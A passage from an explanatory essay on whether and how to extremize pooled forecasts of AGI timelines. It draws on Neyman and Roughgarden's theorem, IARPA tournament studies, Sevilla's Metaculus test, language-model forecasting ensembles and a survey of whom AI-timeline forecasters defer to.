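The factor stays small because it is a compromise between different cases. If ten experts have entirely separate evidence, extremizing by a factor of 10 recovers all of it. If all ten have the same evidence, the average is already perfect, and a factor of 2 makes the pool no better than the prior. The best single factor for both cases is 1.82, which closes 33% of the gap between the prior and a perfect pool in each. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for ten experts is lower, at 1.62, because it is also meant to protect against other patterns of overlap.

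This compromise makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the overlap. It is much less suitable for AGI forecasts if there is good reason to think the forecasters share most of their evidence. The pooler can then either use a factor closer to 1 or keep the factor and include the shared evidence in the baseline. If ten forecasters had only shared evidence, they would all forecast that baseline, and no value of d would move the pool.

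### From squared error to log-odds

Neyman and Roughgarden proved their theorem for averages of real-valued estimates, scored by squared error, but people who extremize AGI forecasts usually work with log-odds. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, applied their factor to the mean log-odds and acknowledged that this went beyond the theorem. He also tested this method on resolved Metaculus questions, and the scores, covered in the next section, are more direct evidence than the theorem for using the factor on log-odds.

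Neyman and Roughgarden's proof splits the squared error into parts that add up, which only works if a forecaster's expected estimate after reading more evidence equals their present one. This is true of probabilities but not of log-odds. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2035 a 20% chance and is about to read a report that will change this to either 50% or 5%. To be consistent, they must think there is a one-in-three chance that it will be 50%, so that their expected probability after reading is still 20%. Their expected log-odds, however, are −1.96, which corresponds to 12%.

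The theorem does cover yes-or-no events if the pooler averages the probabilities themselves, because the outcome can be coded as 1 or 0. But the pooled forecast may then fall below 0% or above 100%. With a baseline of 20%, an average of 5% and d = 1.73, the pooled forecast is −6%. Rounding this up to 0% would not increase the squared error, but it would mean forecasting that AGI by that date is impossible, even though perhaps nobody in the group believes that.

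Neyman considers it an open question whether extremized log-odds have a similar guarantee under KL divergence, an error measure with no upper limit that therefore penalizes false certainty much more severely. According to Sevilla, Neyman also questioned what the prior log-odds would mean in this setting and argued that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data.

In a comment on Sevilla's post, Neyman suspected that a pooler could do better by extremizing less when the forecasts vary little, since agreement suggests overlapping information here, as in the Gaussian model. In the two extreme cases behind the compromise, a pooler could nearly always tell from the variation which factor to use. The variation would not help where each expert has one private piece of information and all share another, because 1.82 is the best factor there however scattered the estimates are. This was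 a conjecture at the time, though Neyman hoped to have formal results soon.

### A 30% forecast of AGI

Suppose the geometric mean of odds gives a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2035. The table shows the results of extremizing this pooled forecast away from four baselines, using Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for a large crowd and a smaller factor.

| Baseline | d = 1.2 | d = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
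| 50% | 27% | 19% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 10% | 36% | 53% |

Extremizing lowers the pool if the baseline is above 30% and raises it if the baseline is below 30%. It can therefore make a forecast less confident. With a baseline of 10% and d = 1.73, it turns a fairly confident No into nearly even odds. The baseline also matters more here than the exact value of d. With the baseline at 50%, raising d from 1.5 to 2 lowers the pool by only about six percentage points, while changing the baseline from 50% to 10% with d = 1.73 raises it by 34 points.

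A baseline of 50% is hard to defend for AGI deadlines. One person can't start from 50% for both AGI by 2030 and AGI by 2050 unless they rule out its arrival between those dates. The same problem arises with whole distributions. Alex Mennen, another commenter on Sevilla's post, argued that extremizing from 50% shouldn't work well if the forecasters' common prior is far from 50%.

Replacing 50% with a low prior can introduce a different error. Suppose 10% is a sensible starting point for someone who has not looked at recent progress in AI, trend charts known to everyone raise it to 30%, and the forecasters' private evidence cancels out. The correct pool is then 30%, whatever the extremizing factor. Extremizing from 10% with d = 1.73 gives 53%, because it counts the evidence from the charts 1.73 times.

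The prior and the correct baseline can be on opposite sides of the pool. If the original prior was 10% but the charts alone supported 45%, a pool of 30% would mean that private evidence had made the forecasters more doubtful on average. Extremizing away from 45% by a factor of 1.73 should then lower the pool to 21%.

This baseline is hard to estimate because hardly anyone publishes a forecast based on shared evidence alone. A later section considers ways to estimate it. Uncertainty about the baseline is a reason for caution. If baselines of 20% and 45% both seem plausible, the corrected forecast could be 39% or 21%, respectively, which are about equally far above and below the pool's 30%. On the log-odds scale, the expected correction is zero whenever the pooler's average estimate of c equals the pool's log-odds. Someone who can't tell whether the shared evidence supports more or less than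 30% therefore has no reason to move the pool either way, even if they are sure that the forecasters have a lot of private evidence.

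## What happened when extremizing was tested on resolved questions?

A pooler who can't work out the overlap or the baseline can still check which extremizing factor would have worked best on resolved questions. Most evidence of this kind comes from one forecasting tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities of world events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

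*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result. The paper gives no score for the same algorithm without extremizing, so the project's victory alone is weak evidence that extremizing helped. Other papers on the same tournament looked at extremizing separately.

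### Factors fitted in the first year

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues extremized the pooled forecast by multiplying the mean log-odds by a single factor. They tested this on forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and it had the best Brier score of the methods they compared. Sevilla points out that the study's confidence interval for the best factor includes 1.73, the value Neyman and Roughgarden recommend for a large crowd.

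Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, fitted separate factors for different forecasters and pools. In the tournament's first year, 1,973 people answered questions that stayed open for 56 days on average. For each of 80 yes-or-no questions, Baron and colleagues split the forecasters in half by self-rated expertise. They then searched for the factor d that gave each half the lowest average Brier score.

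| Forecasters | Pool | Best d | Brier score at d = 1 | Brier score at best d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean of probabilities | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts | Mean of probabilities | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The mean needs a higher factor than the median because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right forecast is 90%, a careless forecaster can be at most ten points too high but as much as ninety points too low, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. These errors have much less effect on the median, so Baron and colleagues attribute its factors, 1.78 and 2.34, to missing information alone. Forecasters who suspect that others have evidence they lack sensibly keep their probabilities closer to 50%, so the pooled forecast is too cautious.

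The self-rated experts' pools needed less extremizing, presumably because the experts felt they were missing less information. After extremizing, the non-experts' pools scored slightly better than the experts'. One possible reason is that the non-experts had more varied evidence, so extremizing could improve their pools more.

These factors are imprecise. Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time and fitted d again, and the results had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.09. Those figures understate the uncertainty because any two of the samples share all but one question and so give similar answers. The standard correction (the jackknife) multiplies the figures by about nine, giving standard errors of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The best long-run factor for the experts' median could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.3.

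Baron and colleagues also left out two questions, one because it was a near miss and the other because it seemed misleading. The mean forecast on the misleading question was on the wrong side of 50%. These are the questions where extremizing hurts accuracy, so omitting even one raises the best factor. In later research, they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

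Mellers and colleagues found that individual forecasters in the tournament were overconfident in every group they examined, including the best one. When forecasters said 100% during the first fifth of the time a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time. The first-year pools were still too cautious, which suggests that combining separate evidence affected the pools more than the forecasters' overconfidence did.

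### A test without hindsight

Researchers chose all these factors after seeing the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues avoided this when they tested their Gaussian partial-information model on 44 superforecasters, whom the project had selected for their first-year results. In the second year, these superforecasters gave probabilities for 123 events, such as France withdrawing at least 500 troops from Mali before 10 April 2013. About 24 of them forecast each event. Satopää's team fitted the model to the forecasts for one event at a time, without using any outcomes.

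The mean of probabilities had a Brier score of 0.132, the mean log-odds 0.128 and the partial-information pool 0.123. Giving every event a 19% chance, the proportion that happened, would have scored 0.152. The partial-information pool improved on that by 0.029, compared with 0.024 for the mean log-odds. It was the best calibrated of the pools and the best at separating the events that happened from the rest.

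This is encouraging for extremizing, but the gain is small, and Satopää and colleagues present the test as a simple demonstration rather than a thorough evaluation. Only 23 of the 123 events happened. Extremizing lowers any forecast that is already below 50%, so it would also have improved the scores if the superforecasters had overestimated how often things change. The Brier scores don't show whether they made that error or were too cautious.

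### Superforecasters who worked together

Satopää and colleagues write that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs "very little or no extremizing", which is the finding closest to the case of AGI. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites a similar observation by Tetlock and Gardner (2015) that extremizing doesn't help these teams much.

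Satopää and colleagues explain this result by what the superforecasters knew and how they worked. In the second year, the project put its 60 best forecasters into five teams of twelve. Members could share news articles and reasons on a website, and they revised their forecasts often, making an average of 7.8 per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone and 1.6 for ordinary teams. By the time a team had finished with a question, there was probably little useful evidence that only one member had used.

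Like such a team, AGI forecasters have read much of the same material. If sharing evidence removed the need to extremize, the factors of 2 or 3 from the first year are a poor guide to AGI forecasts, and a factor close to 1 is better. Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that evidence known to every forecaster but not to the pooler can make anti-extremizing the right policy. However, they tested their methods on loan defaults and faulty used cars, using forecasts from algorithms rather than people.

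Superforecaster teams and other forecasters took part in the same tournament, chose from the same list of questions and had the same scoring rule. Easier questions or different incentives are therefore unlikely to explain why the teams needed so little extremizing.

The superforecaster results don't separate teamwork from skill, because the project chose superforecasters for their accuracy and then put all of them into teams. Skill could reduce the need for extremizing even without teamwork. If two people each know 80% of the relevant information on a question, they must have at least three quarters of their information in common, even if they have never met. Effort is another possible explanation, since someone who revises a forecast eight times will miss less of what other people have found.

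For AGI, it matters which explanation is right. In the Gaussian model, the average forecast of people who share all their evidence needs no extremizing, however little they know. That would apply to AGI forecasters who rely on the same few sources. But if the teams' averages needed no correction because each member already knew nearly everything relevant, the finding has little bearing on AGI, since nobody knows that much about what will determine when it arrives.

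In its first year, the project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25. Mellers and colleagues found that team members were the most accurate and that people who couldn't see others' forecasts were the least accurate. They compared individual accuracy, though, and don't report the best extremizing factor for each group. Fitting d separately to the three groups would be a much cleaner test of whether sharing evidence reduces the need to extremize. The group that worked alone but saw others' forecasts would be especially informative, because people on Metaculus can usually see the crowd's forecast too.

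The finding about teams is in some tension with the test on 44 superforecasters, where the extremizing pool scored best. One possible explanation is that the test combined superforecasters from different teams. Members of one team may have had much the same evidence, while each team still had some that the others lacked. Another is that a gain of 0.005 is what "very little" extremizing would produce. Satopää and colleagues give no factor or score for individual teams, so the finding is best treated as an informed summary by people who knew the data well. It deserves more weight for AGI than the first-year factors do, because it concerns forecasters who shared their evidence, but it doesn't provide an extremizing factor to apply to AGI forecasts.

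### Sevilla's test on Metaculus

Sevilla tested extremizing on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. He gave newer forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does. His main measure was the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

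| Method | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 36% forecast for every question | 0.652 | 0.230 |
| Median | 0.381 | 0.121 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.370 | 0.116 |
| Neyman's factor, moving away from 50% | 0.351 | 0.111 |
| Fitted factor of 1.55, moving away from 50% | 0.350 | 0.111 |
| Neyman's factor, moving away from 36% | 0.340 | 0.106 |

The log scores imply that the mean log-odds gave a typical probability of 69% to what happened, and that the fitted factor raised this to 70.5%. The best method in the table reached 71%. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any of the extremizing. It improved the score of the mean log-odds from 0.410 to 0.370, twice the gain from the fitted factor.

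Sevilla chose the factor of 1.55 because it gave approximately the best log score on these same 899 questions, so nobody could have known it while the questions were open. Choosing d in hindsight overstates the benefit of extremizing, since some value of d will improve past scores unless the forecasts happened to need no correction at all. But the overstatement is small when only one number is fitted to 899 questions. By a common rule of thumb (Akaike's), it is about 1/899, or 0.001, compared with a gain of 0.020.

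Neyman's factor depends only on the number of forecasters, so Sevilla didn't have to tune it to the outcomes. It still scored 0.351, almost the same as the fitted factor, which is further reason to think that the gain wasn't just the result of fitting. This persuaded him to tentatively recommend extremizing by default.

The 36% baseline is the proportion of Metaculus questions that had resolved Yes. Sevilla could calculate it only after the fact, which he calls "in a sense cheating". To see whether forecasters could have relied on the rate in advance, he repeatedly resampled 995 resolved questions and tracked the rate over the platform's history. Both checks suggested that the rate was fairly stable, though he considers them weak evidence.

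A stable rate would make the method usable on the next batch of Metaculus questions, but AGI has no comparable rate. The 36% comes from a mixture of questions about elections, science, technology and other topics, and there is no reason to use it as the starting point for weighing evidence about AGI. Still, replacing 50% with 36% improved the score by 0.011, more than half the gain from Neyman's factor over the plain mean log-odds.

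### Simon M's objection

Simon M, whose script Sevilla adapted for his test, didn't think Metaculus users should extremize future forecasts. He said that, by Metaculus' own measure, its crowd had been 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident since. Extremizing the older forecasts was bound to improve their scores, but that doesn't mean it would improve new ones, because the crowd had largely corrected the error. He was discussing Sevilla's earlier attempts to extremize Metaculus forecasts by 1.5, but his argument applies equally to the 899 questions.

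Sevilla replied that the crowd's confidence probably changes slowly, so a factor fitted to the last 100 questions should still help on the next 100. He was about 70% confident of this. He added that a factor of 1.5 had also worked on the most recent 330 questions. Simon M agreed that slow change was the most persuasive argument for extremizing, but when he tried the rolling method on the last 200 or so questions, the extremized pool was only marginally ahead. He offered to bet against Sevilla at 70% odds.

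A rolling test is the right design because each step uses only what a pooler would have known at the time, but 200 questions are too few for a firm answer. Suppose a typical pooled forecast is 80% or 20%. Extremizing by 1.5 then improves the log score by about 0.1 when the forecast is on the right side of 50%, and worsens it by about 0.6 when it is on the wrong side. Over 200 questions, chance would move the average by about 0.02 in either direction, which is as large as the gain in Sevilla's test. The result therefore doesn't show whether the benefit disappeared or persisted but was hidden by bad luck.

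Simon M's calibration figures are therefore better evidence for his view than the rolling test. Metaculus' own extremized pool did only slightly better than the Community Prediction in 2021, which also fits his view.

Simon M also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts. They may then take account of evidence they haven't found themselves, and they have less reason to keep their forecasts closer to 50% because of what others might know. He thought this applied even more to betting markets, where the price already combines the traders' information. The argument fits the finding about superforecaster teams, though forecasters learn much less from seeing a number than from hearing the reasons for it.

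However, it can't easily explain why the underconfidence faded unless forecasters came to rely more on the crowd's forecast over time. They may instead have learned from their scores. Either way, the best factor for a crowd can change within a few years. The newest questions in these tests had resolved by the end of 2021, so even a precise factor estimated from them would describe a crowd from five years ago.

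### From short questions to the date of AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) applies tournament results directly to AGI. The essay cites Tetlock's work on the tournament for the claim that a diverse group's 30% should become 15% or 10%, so it suggests that a reader who settles on about 20% for AGI after considering several people's views might lower that to 10% or 7%.

This keeps the ratio between the probabilities constant, rather than the extremizing factor d. Moving 30% to 15% or 10% takes a d of about 2.0 or 2.6, which would lower 20% to 5.5% or 2.7%. A more basic problem is that the argument requires a group with diverse evidence. The essay states this condition, but it is the one AGI forecasters are least likely to meet. If the group were more like a superforecaster team, the 20% should hardly move.

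The choice of reference group greatly affects the extremized forecast. If the pooled forecast for AGI by the end of 2035 is 30%, the factor for non-experts' medians in the tournament's first year lowers it to 12%, and Sevilla's fitted factor lowers it to 21%. A factor of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The tested questions also had much shorter waits for an answer than the AGI question. Mellers and colleagues report that the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average over the two years. Decisive news often arrives while such questions are still open, and some forecasters read it before others. Superforecasters' average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.25 in the first week of a question to 0.07 in the last. An extremizing factor fitted to these questions partly reflects this late stage, when forecasters may have plenty of private evidence for extremizing to recover.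 A forecast of AGI by 2035 is probably still in its early stage.

Baron and colleagues expect less need for extremizing when more of the uncertainty is irreducible, meaning that no available evidence could remove it. Forecasters then know that other people have little to add, so they have less reason to moderate their own forecasts. Much of the uncertainty about AGI may be irreducible, since AGI depends on discoveries and investments that nobody has made yet. Baron and colleagues didn't test this expectation, and the Gaussian model gives it only limited support. With ten forecasters and an overlap of 0.2, reducing each person's share of the available information from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the extremizing factor on the probit scale only from 4.2 to 3.6.

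Tournament forecasters also saw their scores, so they could learn whether they were too timid or too bold. Metaculus users apparently did learn something like this over several years. AGI forecasters have had no such feedback on the AGI question itself. Their pool could be underconfident, as Metaculus was before 2020, or overconfident, and experience with short-term questions can't show which.

A fitted factor is also a compromise between questions. Baron and colleagues didn't fit the factor d to each question separately, because the best value would have been negative after a surprising outcome and extremely high after an unsurprising one. With a single AGI forecast, gains on other questions can't offset a mistake.

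The pattern across the tests is therefore more useful for AGI than any fitted number. Factors were high for volunteers in the tournament's first year, lower for those who thought they knew more, and close to 1 for teams that shared what they found. No study isolated the effect of sharing on the best factor, but the pattern agrees with the theory. It supports a factor close to 1 for AGI forecasters who follow each other's work, and a higher one only when pooling groups with largely separate evidence.

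## Which other errors make extremizing help or harm?

Even if all AGI forecasters had used the same evidence, the best extremizing factor might not be 1. Forecasters also make random errors, hedge too much or too little, and sometimes share a mistaken model. Extremizing corrects some of these errors and worsens others.

### Noise and hedging

Baron and colleagues explain the high factors from the tournament's first year with a simple model. Each question has a best probability, the one someone with all the available information would give. Each forecaster perceives it with an error that is symmetric on the log-odds scale. The error arises partly because people have different evidence and partly because they turn feelings of certainty into numbers imprecisely. The forecaster then hedges by multiplying their log-odds by a number c below 1, to allow for the evidence they think they are missing.

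Errors that are symmetric in log odds distort the mean of probabilities but not the median or the geometric mean of odds. Suppose three forecasters have the same evidence, which supports a 10% chance of AGI by some deadline, or odds of 1 to 9. One reports 10%. Another triples the odds by mistake and reports 25%, and the third divides them by three and reports 3.6%. The median and the geometric mean of odds both give 10%, but the mean of probabilities is 12.9%. Extremizing that mean by a factor of 1.15 would bring it back to 10%.

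Hedging affects all three pools, and the pooler can undo it by multiplying the log-odds by 1/c. Noise doesn't shift the median, so the best factor for the median gives an estimate of c. The tournament's factors of 1.78 for self-rated experts and 2.34 for non-experts imply that the experts kept 56% of their log-odds and the non-experts 43%. Baron and colleagues estimated the noise from the gap between the factors for the mean and the median. Before hedging, its standard deviation was about 2.5 in log-odds for the experts and 3.0 for the non-experts. An expert whose error was one standard deviation too high would still say 80% after hedging when the best probability was 50%.

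If the forecasters' information overlapped completely, the noise would be the only remaining reason to extremize. In the model, forecasters who know they have all the available information don't hedge, and the factor for the median is 1. But people can have all the same information and still know very little. They should then hedge, and the pooler should keep the hedge because nobody in the pool has the missing evidence. Removing it would make the pool as confident as someone much better informed than any of its members.

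Extremizing improves the pooled forecast even when forecasters all have the same information, if they hedge more than their ignorance justifies. AGI forecasters might hedge too much if they assume that employees of AI companies have decisive private knowledge, when those employees are nearly as uncertain as everyone else.

Corrections for noise and for missing evidence also need different baselines. Noise pulls the mean of probabilities towards 50%, whatever the forecasters initially believed. Missing private evidence leaves the pool too close to the probability that the shared evidence supports. Using the median, as Metaculus does, can avoid the pull towards 50%, so noise gives little reason to extremize Metaculus's AGI forecasts.

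The model also assumes that errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that if the forecasters' evidence were biased against what happened, the effect would look like hedging. A fitted factor of 2 could therefore reflect biased evidence instead of hedging.

### Bias, information and noise

Baron and colleagues' measure of noise includes both differences in evidence and carelessness, but a pooler can recover information only from the differences in evidence. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces the BIN model, which separates the two. It compares two groups of forecasters on questions with known outcomes and estimates three quantities for each group. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes,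 and noise is the part that doesn't. The model then estimates how much each quantity contributes to the difference between the groups' Brier scores.

The researchers applied it to four years of the intelligence community's tournaments. Noise affected accuracy much more than they had expected, according to Knowledge at Wharton. According to a summary of the paper in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also improved information in the short term and reduced bias in the long term.

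This complicates the finding that superforecaster teams needed little extremizing. If teamwork made their forecasts less noisy as well as spreading evidence, both effects would have reduced the correction that the mean of probabilities needed. AGI forecasters who read the same essays share evidence, but they don't necessarily have colleagues who notice their mistakes.

Noise can also be a reason to anti-extremize. A noisy forecaster's 10% and 90% forecasts are too extreme on average, since some of them are that far from the middle only because of error. Averaging removes such errors if they are independent and the pool is large. Much of the error remains when only three people are pooled, and errors that all the forecasters share remain however many are pooled.

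In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the same model to compare pooling methods. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. This fits the partial-information argument and suggests that when forecasters have little private evidence, pooling may offer little beyond the noise reduction that a plain average already provides.

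### When to anti-extremize

Lichtendahl and colleagues extended their work on Bayesian ensembles in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, which defines extremizing as moving the average probability away from the base rate rather than from 50%. On several public data sets, their method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases. It anti-extremized much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others were below it.

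An example shows why bracketing can matter. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters have independent evidence. The first has evidence that multiplies the odds by 6, so forecasts 40%. The table gives two possibilities for the second forecaster.

| Second forecaster's evidence | Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Correct pool | Factor d, moving from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the odds by 3 | 40% and 25% | 32.5% | 66.7% | 1.97 |
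| Divides the odds by 3 | 40% and 3.6% | 21.8% | 18.2% | 0.75 |

When both forecasts are above the base rate, the evidence adds up and the average needs a lot of extremizing. In the second row, the evidence partly cancels out, but the doubtful forecast has little effect on the mean of probabilities because 3.6% is only about six points below the base rate, while 40% is thirty points above it. The average is therefore too high and should move back towards 10%.

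The geometric mean of odds avoids this problem. In the second row it is 13.6%, which is too close to the base rate and needs extremizing by a factor of 2. So the averaging method can determine whether a set of forecasts needs extremizing or anti-extremizing. AGI forecasts are so scattered that they will often fall on both sides of any plausible baseline, which makes it risky to extremize their mean probability. Lichtendahl and colleagues' percentages come from very different forecasts, so they don't show how often this would happen with AGI.

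### Ensembles of language models

Language models make a good test case because they share much of their training data and can answer the same question many times. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements between these probabilities and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, the system extremizes the result by √3, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for a large crowd.

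Alur and colleagues tested the parts of the system on ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets and regularly updated data sets. The table shows the results on one set of questions, without the supervisor.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs, with scaling fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Mean of ten runs, extremized by √3 | 0.1076 |
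| Mean of ten runs, with scaling fitted to other questions in the same set | 0.1071 |

Extremizing improved the score by 0.0064, more than the 0.0042 gained from averaging ten runs. But scaling fitted to a different benchmark achieved only about half the gain of scaling fitted to the same set, even though both benchmarks consist of ordinary forecasting questions. An extremizing factor borrowed for AGI forecasts would have to carry over to a much less similar question.

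Alur and colleagues' explanation is that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of training on human feedback. A model might forecast 60% when 85% would be right. In one of their examples, a model forecast whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would last another month. It lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to hedge against remote possibilities, such as a record set in a time trial.

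Combining information could also explain some of the gain, since ten independent searches may turn up different articles. Extremizing a single run could separate the explanations, because a single run has no other forecasts to combine with and any improvement must come from correcting its own errors. The comparison in the table can't separate them because it extremizes ten runs together. Hedging seems the likelier main cause, since copies of one model have the same training and search much the same news, but this is only an inference.

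If hedging is the cause, it varies among language models. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried the same factor of √3 on a system that used GPT-5.1, with newer ForecastBench questions. Extremizing slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417. The researchers also had the system forecast each event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Averaging cut the squared error in these sums by 76%, but extremizing increased it by 61% because it enlarged the system's random errors along with whatever the system had got right.

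The evidence that combining information improves forecasts is better when the models are different. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of language models on ForecastBench. A weighted sum of the two forecasts, with weights fitted to separate data, did at least as well as the better model in 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the plain mean. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so the fitting could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. But Peng and colleagues found that recalibrating each model separately could not generally account for the gains, so the second model contributed something of its own.

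Adding a third, fourth or fifth model brought little further benefit. That would be expected if the models' errors or information overlap heavily, and Peng and colleagues cite Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who show that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested how well people and models could rank new business ventures, an ensemble of all 20 models and an ensemble of the top three both did worse than the best single model. Extremizing wouldn't have helped, because applying the same factor to every forecast leaves their order unchanged.

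Shared training data does not guarantee that models use the same information. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on the same 7,076 questions and varied only the scoring rule used as the reward. The copies trained on the log score and the Brier score were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1653 and 0.1648 respectively. According to the BIN model, however, lower noise accounted for more of the improvement in the log-score copy, and better information accounted for more of it in the Brier-score copy. This difference persisted when they retrained both copies with other random seeds. Two AGI forecasters who read the same material could differ in the same way, and their accuracy alone wouldn't reveal it.

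For AGI forecasts, the Bridgewater results weaken the argument that high overlap alone justifies a factor of 1. A group that shares nearly all its evidence may still benefit from a factor of 1.73 if its members are too timid. But the pooler would need evidence that they are, and the results for GPT-5.1 show how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters make. Suppose everyone extrapolates the same trend in AI progress, and the trend leaves out something important. The forecasts average 20% for AGI by some deadline, but the same evidence, properly understood, supports 40%. Adding forecasters who use the same trend will only keep the average near 20%. Extremizing away from 50% with d = 1.5 lowers the pooled forecast to 11%, even further from 40%.

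This pool needs a shift, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast. The table compares a shift that doubles the odds with extremizing away from 50%.

| Pooled forecast | Odds doubled | Extremized with d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 82.4% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

A shift that corrects systematic underestimation raises every forecast, while extremizing raises forecasts above 50% and lowers those below it, so the two corrections agree in direction only when the pool is above 50%. On a question that most forecasters consider unlikely, such as AGI within a year or two, extremizing from 50% would make systematic underestimation worse.

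A pooler can also apply both corrections at once:

new log-odds = b + d × mean log-odds

Here b is the shift. If d is not 1, this formula is equivalent to extremizing from a different baseline, with log-odds of b/(1−d). For example, extremizing by 1.5 from 50% and then doubling the odds is the same as extremizing by 1.5 from 20%. We therefore can't tell from scores on past questions whether a baseline of 20% works because forecasters started there or because they were biased. In Sevilla's test on Metaculus, replacing 50% with a baseline of 36% improved the scores. With d = 1.73, that change multiplies the odds of every extremized forecast by about 1.5, so it may have helped partly by correcting a bias in the extremized forecasts.

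The two corrections had opposite effects on the accuracy of the GPT-5.1 forecasts. When Yuan and colleagues lowered every forecast by multiplying it by the same number below 1, the Brier score improved by 1.2%. Extremizing the same forecasts worsened it by 1.7%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the system's higher forecasts were too high and that its forecasts were not generally underconfident.

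Resolved questions about AI benchmarks could reveal a shared bias among AI forecasters. Suppose experts gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of being reached by its deadline, and six were reached. Raising their log-odds by 1.25 would have turned 30% into 60%, whereas extremizing from 50% would have pushed the forecast below 30%. But ten forecasts of 30% can show only that the experts were too low at that level. A researcher also needs questions on which they gave high probabilities to find out whether they were too timid, meaning that their forecasts were too close to 50%. If experts always underestimate progress, both their 30% and 70% events will happen more often than forecast. If they are merely timid, their 70% events will happen more often than forecast, but their 30% events will happen less often.

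Ten milestones may also provide much less evidence than ten independent tests, because a single advance in training methods can push models past several benchmarks in the same year. A bias in benchmark forecasts also need not carry over to AGI forecasts. Experts could underestimate how fast test scores will rise and still overestimate how soon high scores will lead to a system that can do about everything a skilled human can do. On Metaculus's resolved AI questions, there was weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. To justify shifting AGI forecasts, a pooler would need better evidence of which direction to shift them and some reason to think the same bias affects them.

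## How much of their evidence do AGI forecasters share?

The best extremizing factor depends heavily on the information overlap λ among forecasters, but there appears to be no published estimate of λ for AGI forecasters. The available evidence is indirect: a survey of whom people defer to, accounts of what some teams read together, and the sources forecasters give for their own numbers.

### Whom people defer to

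In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports an October 2022 online survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk. He asked them whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. The most common answers were the respondents' own views and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

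Some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke also grouped the answers. He put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's best-known model in one cluster, and Yudkowsky and his research institute, MIRI, in another. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself.

Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke doubts that the respondents were representative even of the forums' users. He didn't ask how much weight they gave each person, and they may have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves. A commenter suspected that some people claimed a view of their own because it sounds better. Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to those named most often. If either suspicion is right, the survey understates deference.

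Before publishing these results, Clarke (2022) worried in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that everything people knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people, and that others would then become too confident by treating each repetition as new evidence.

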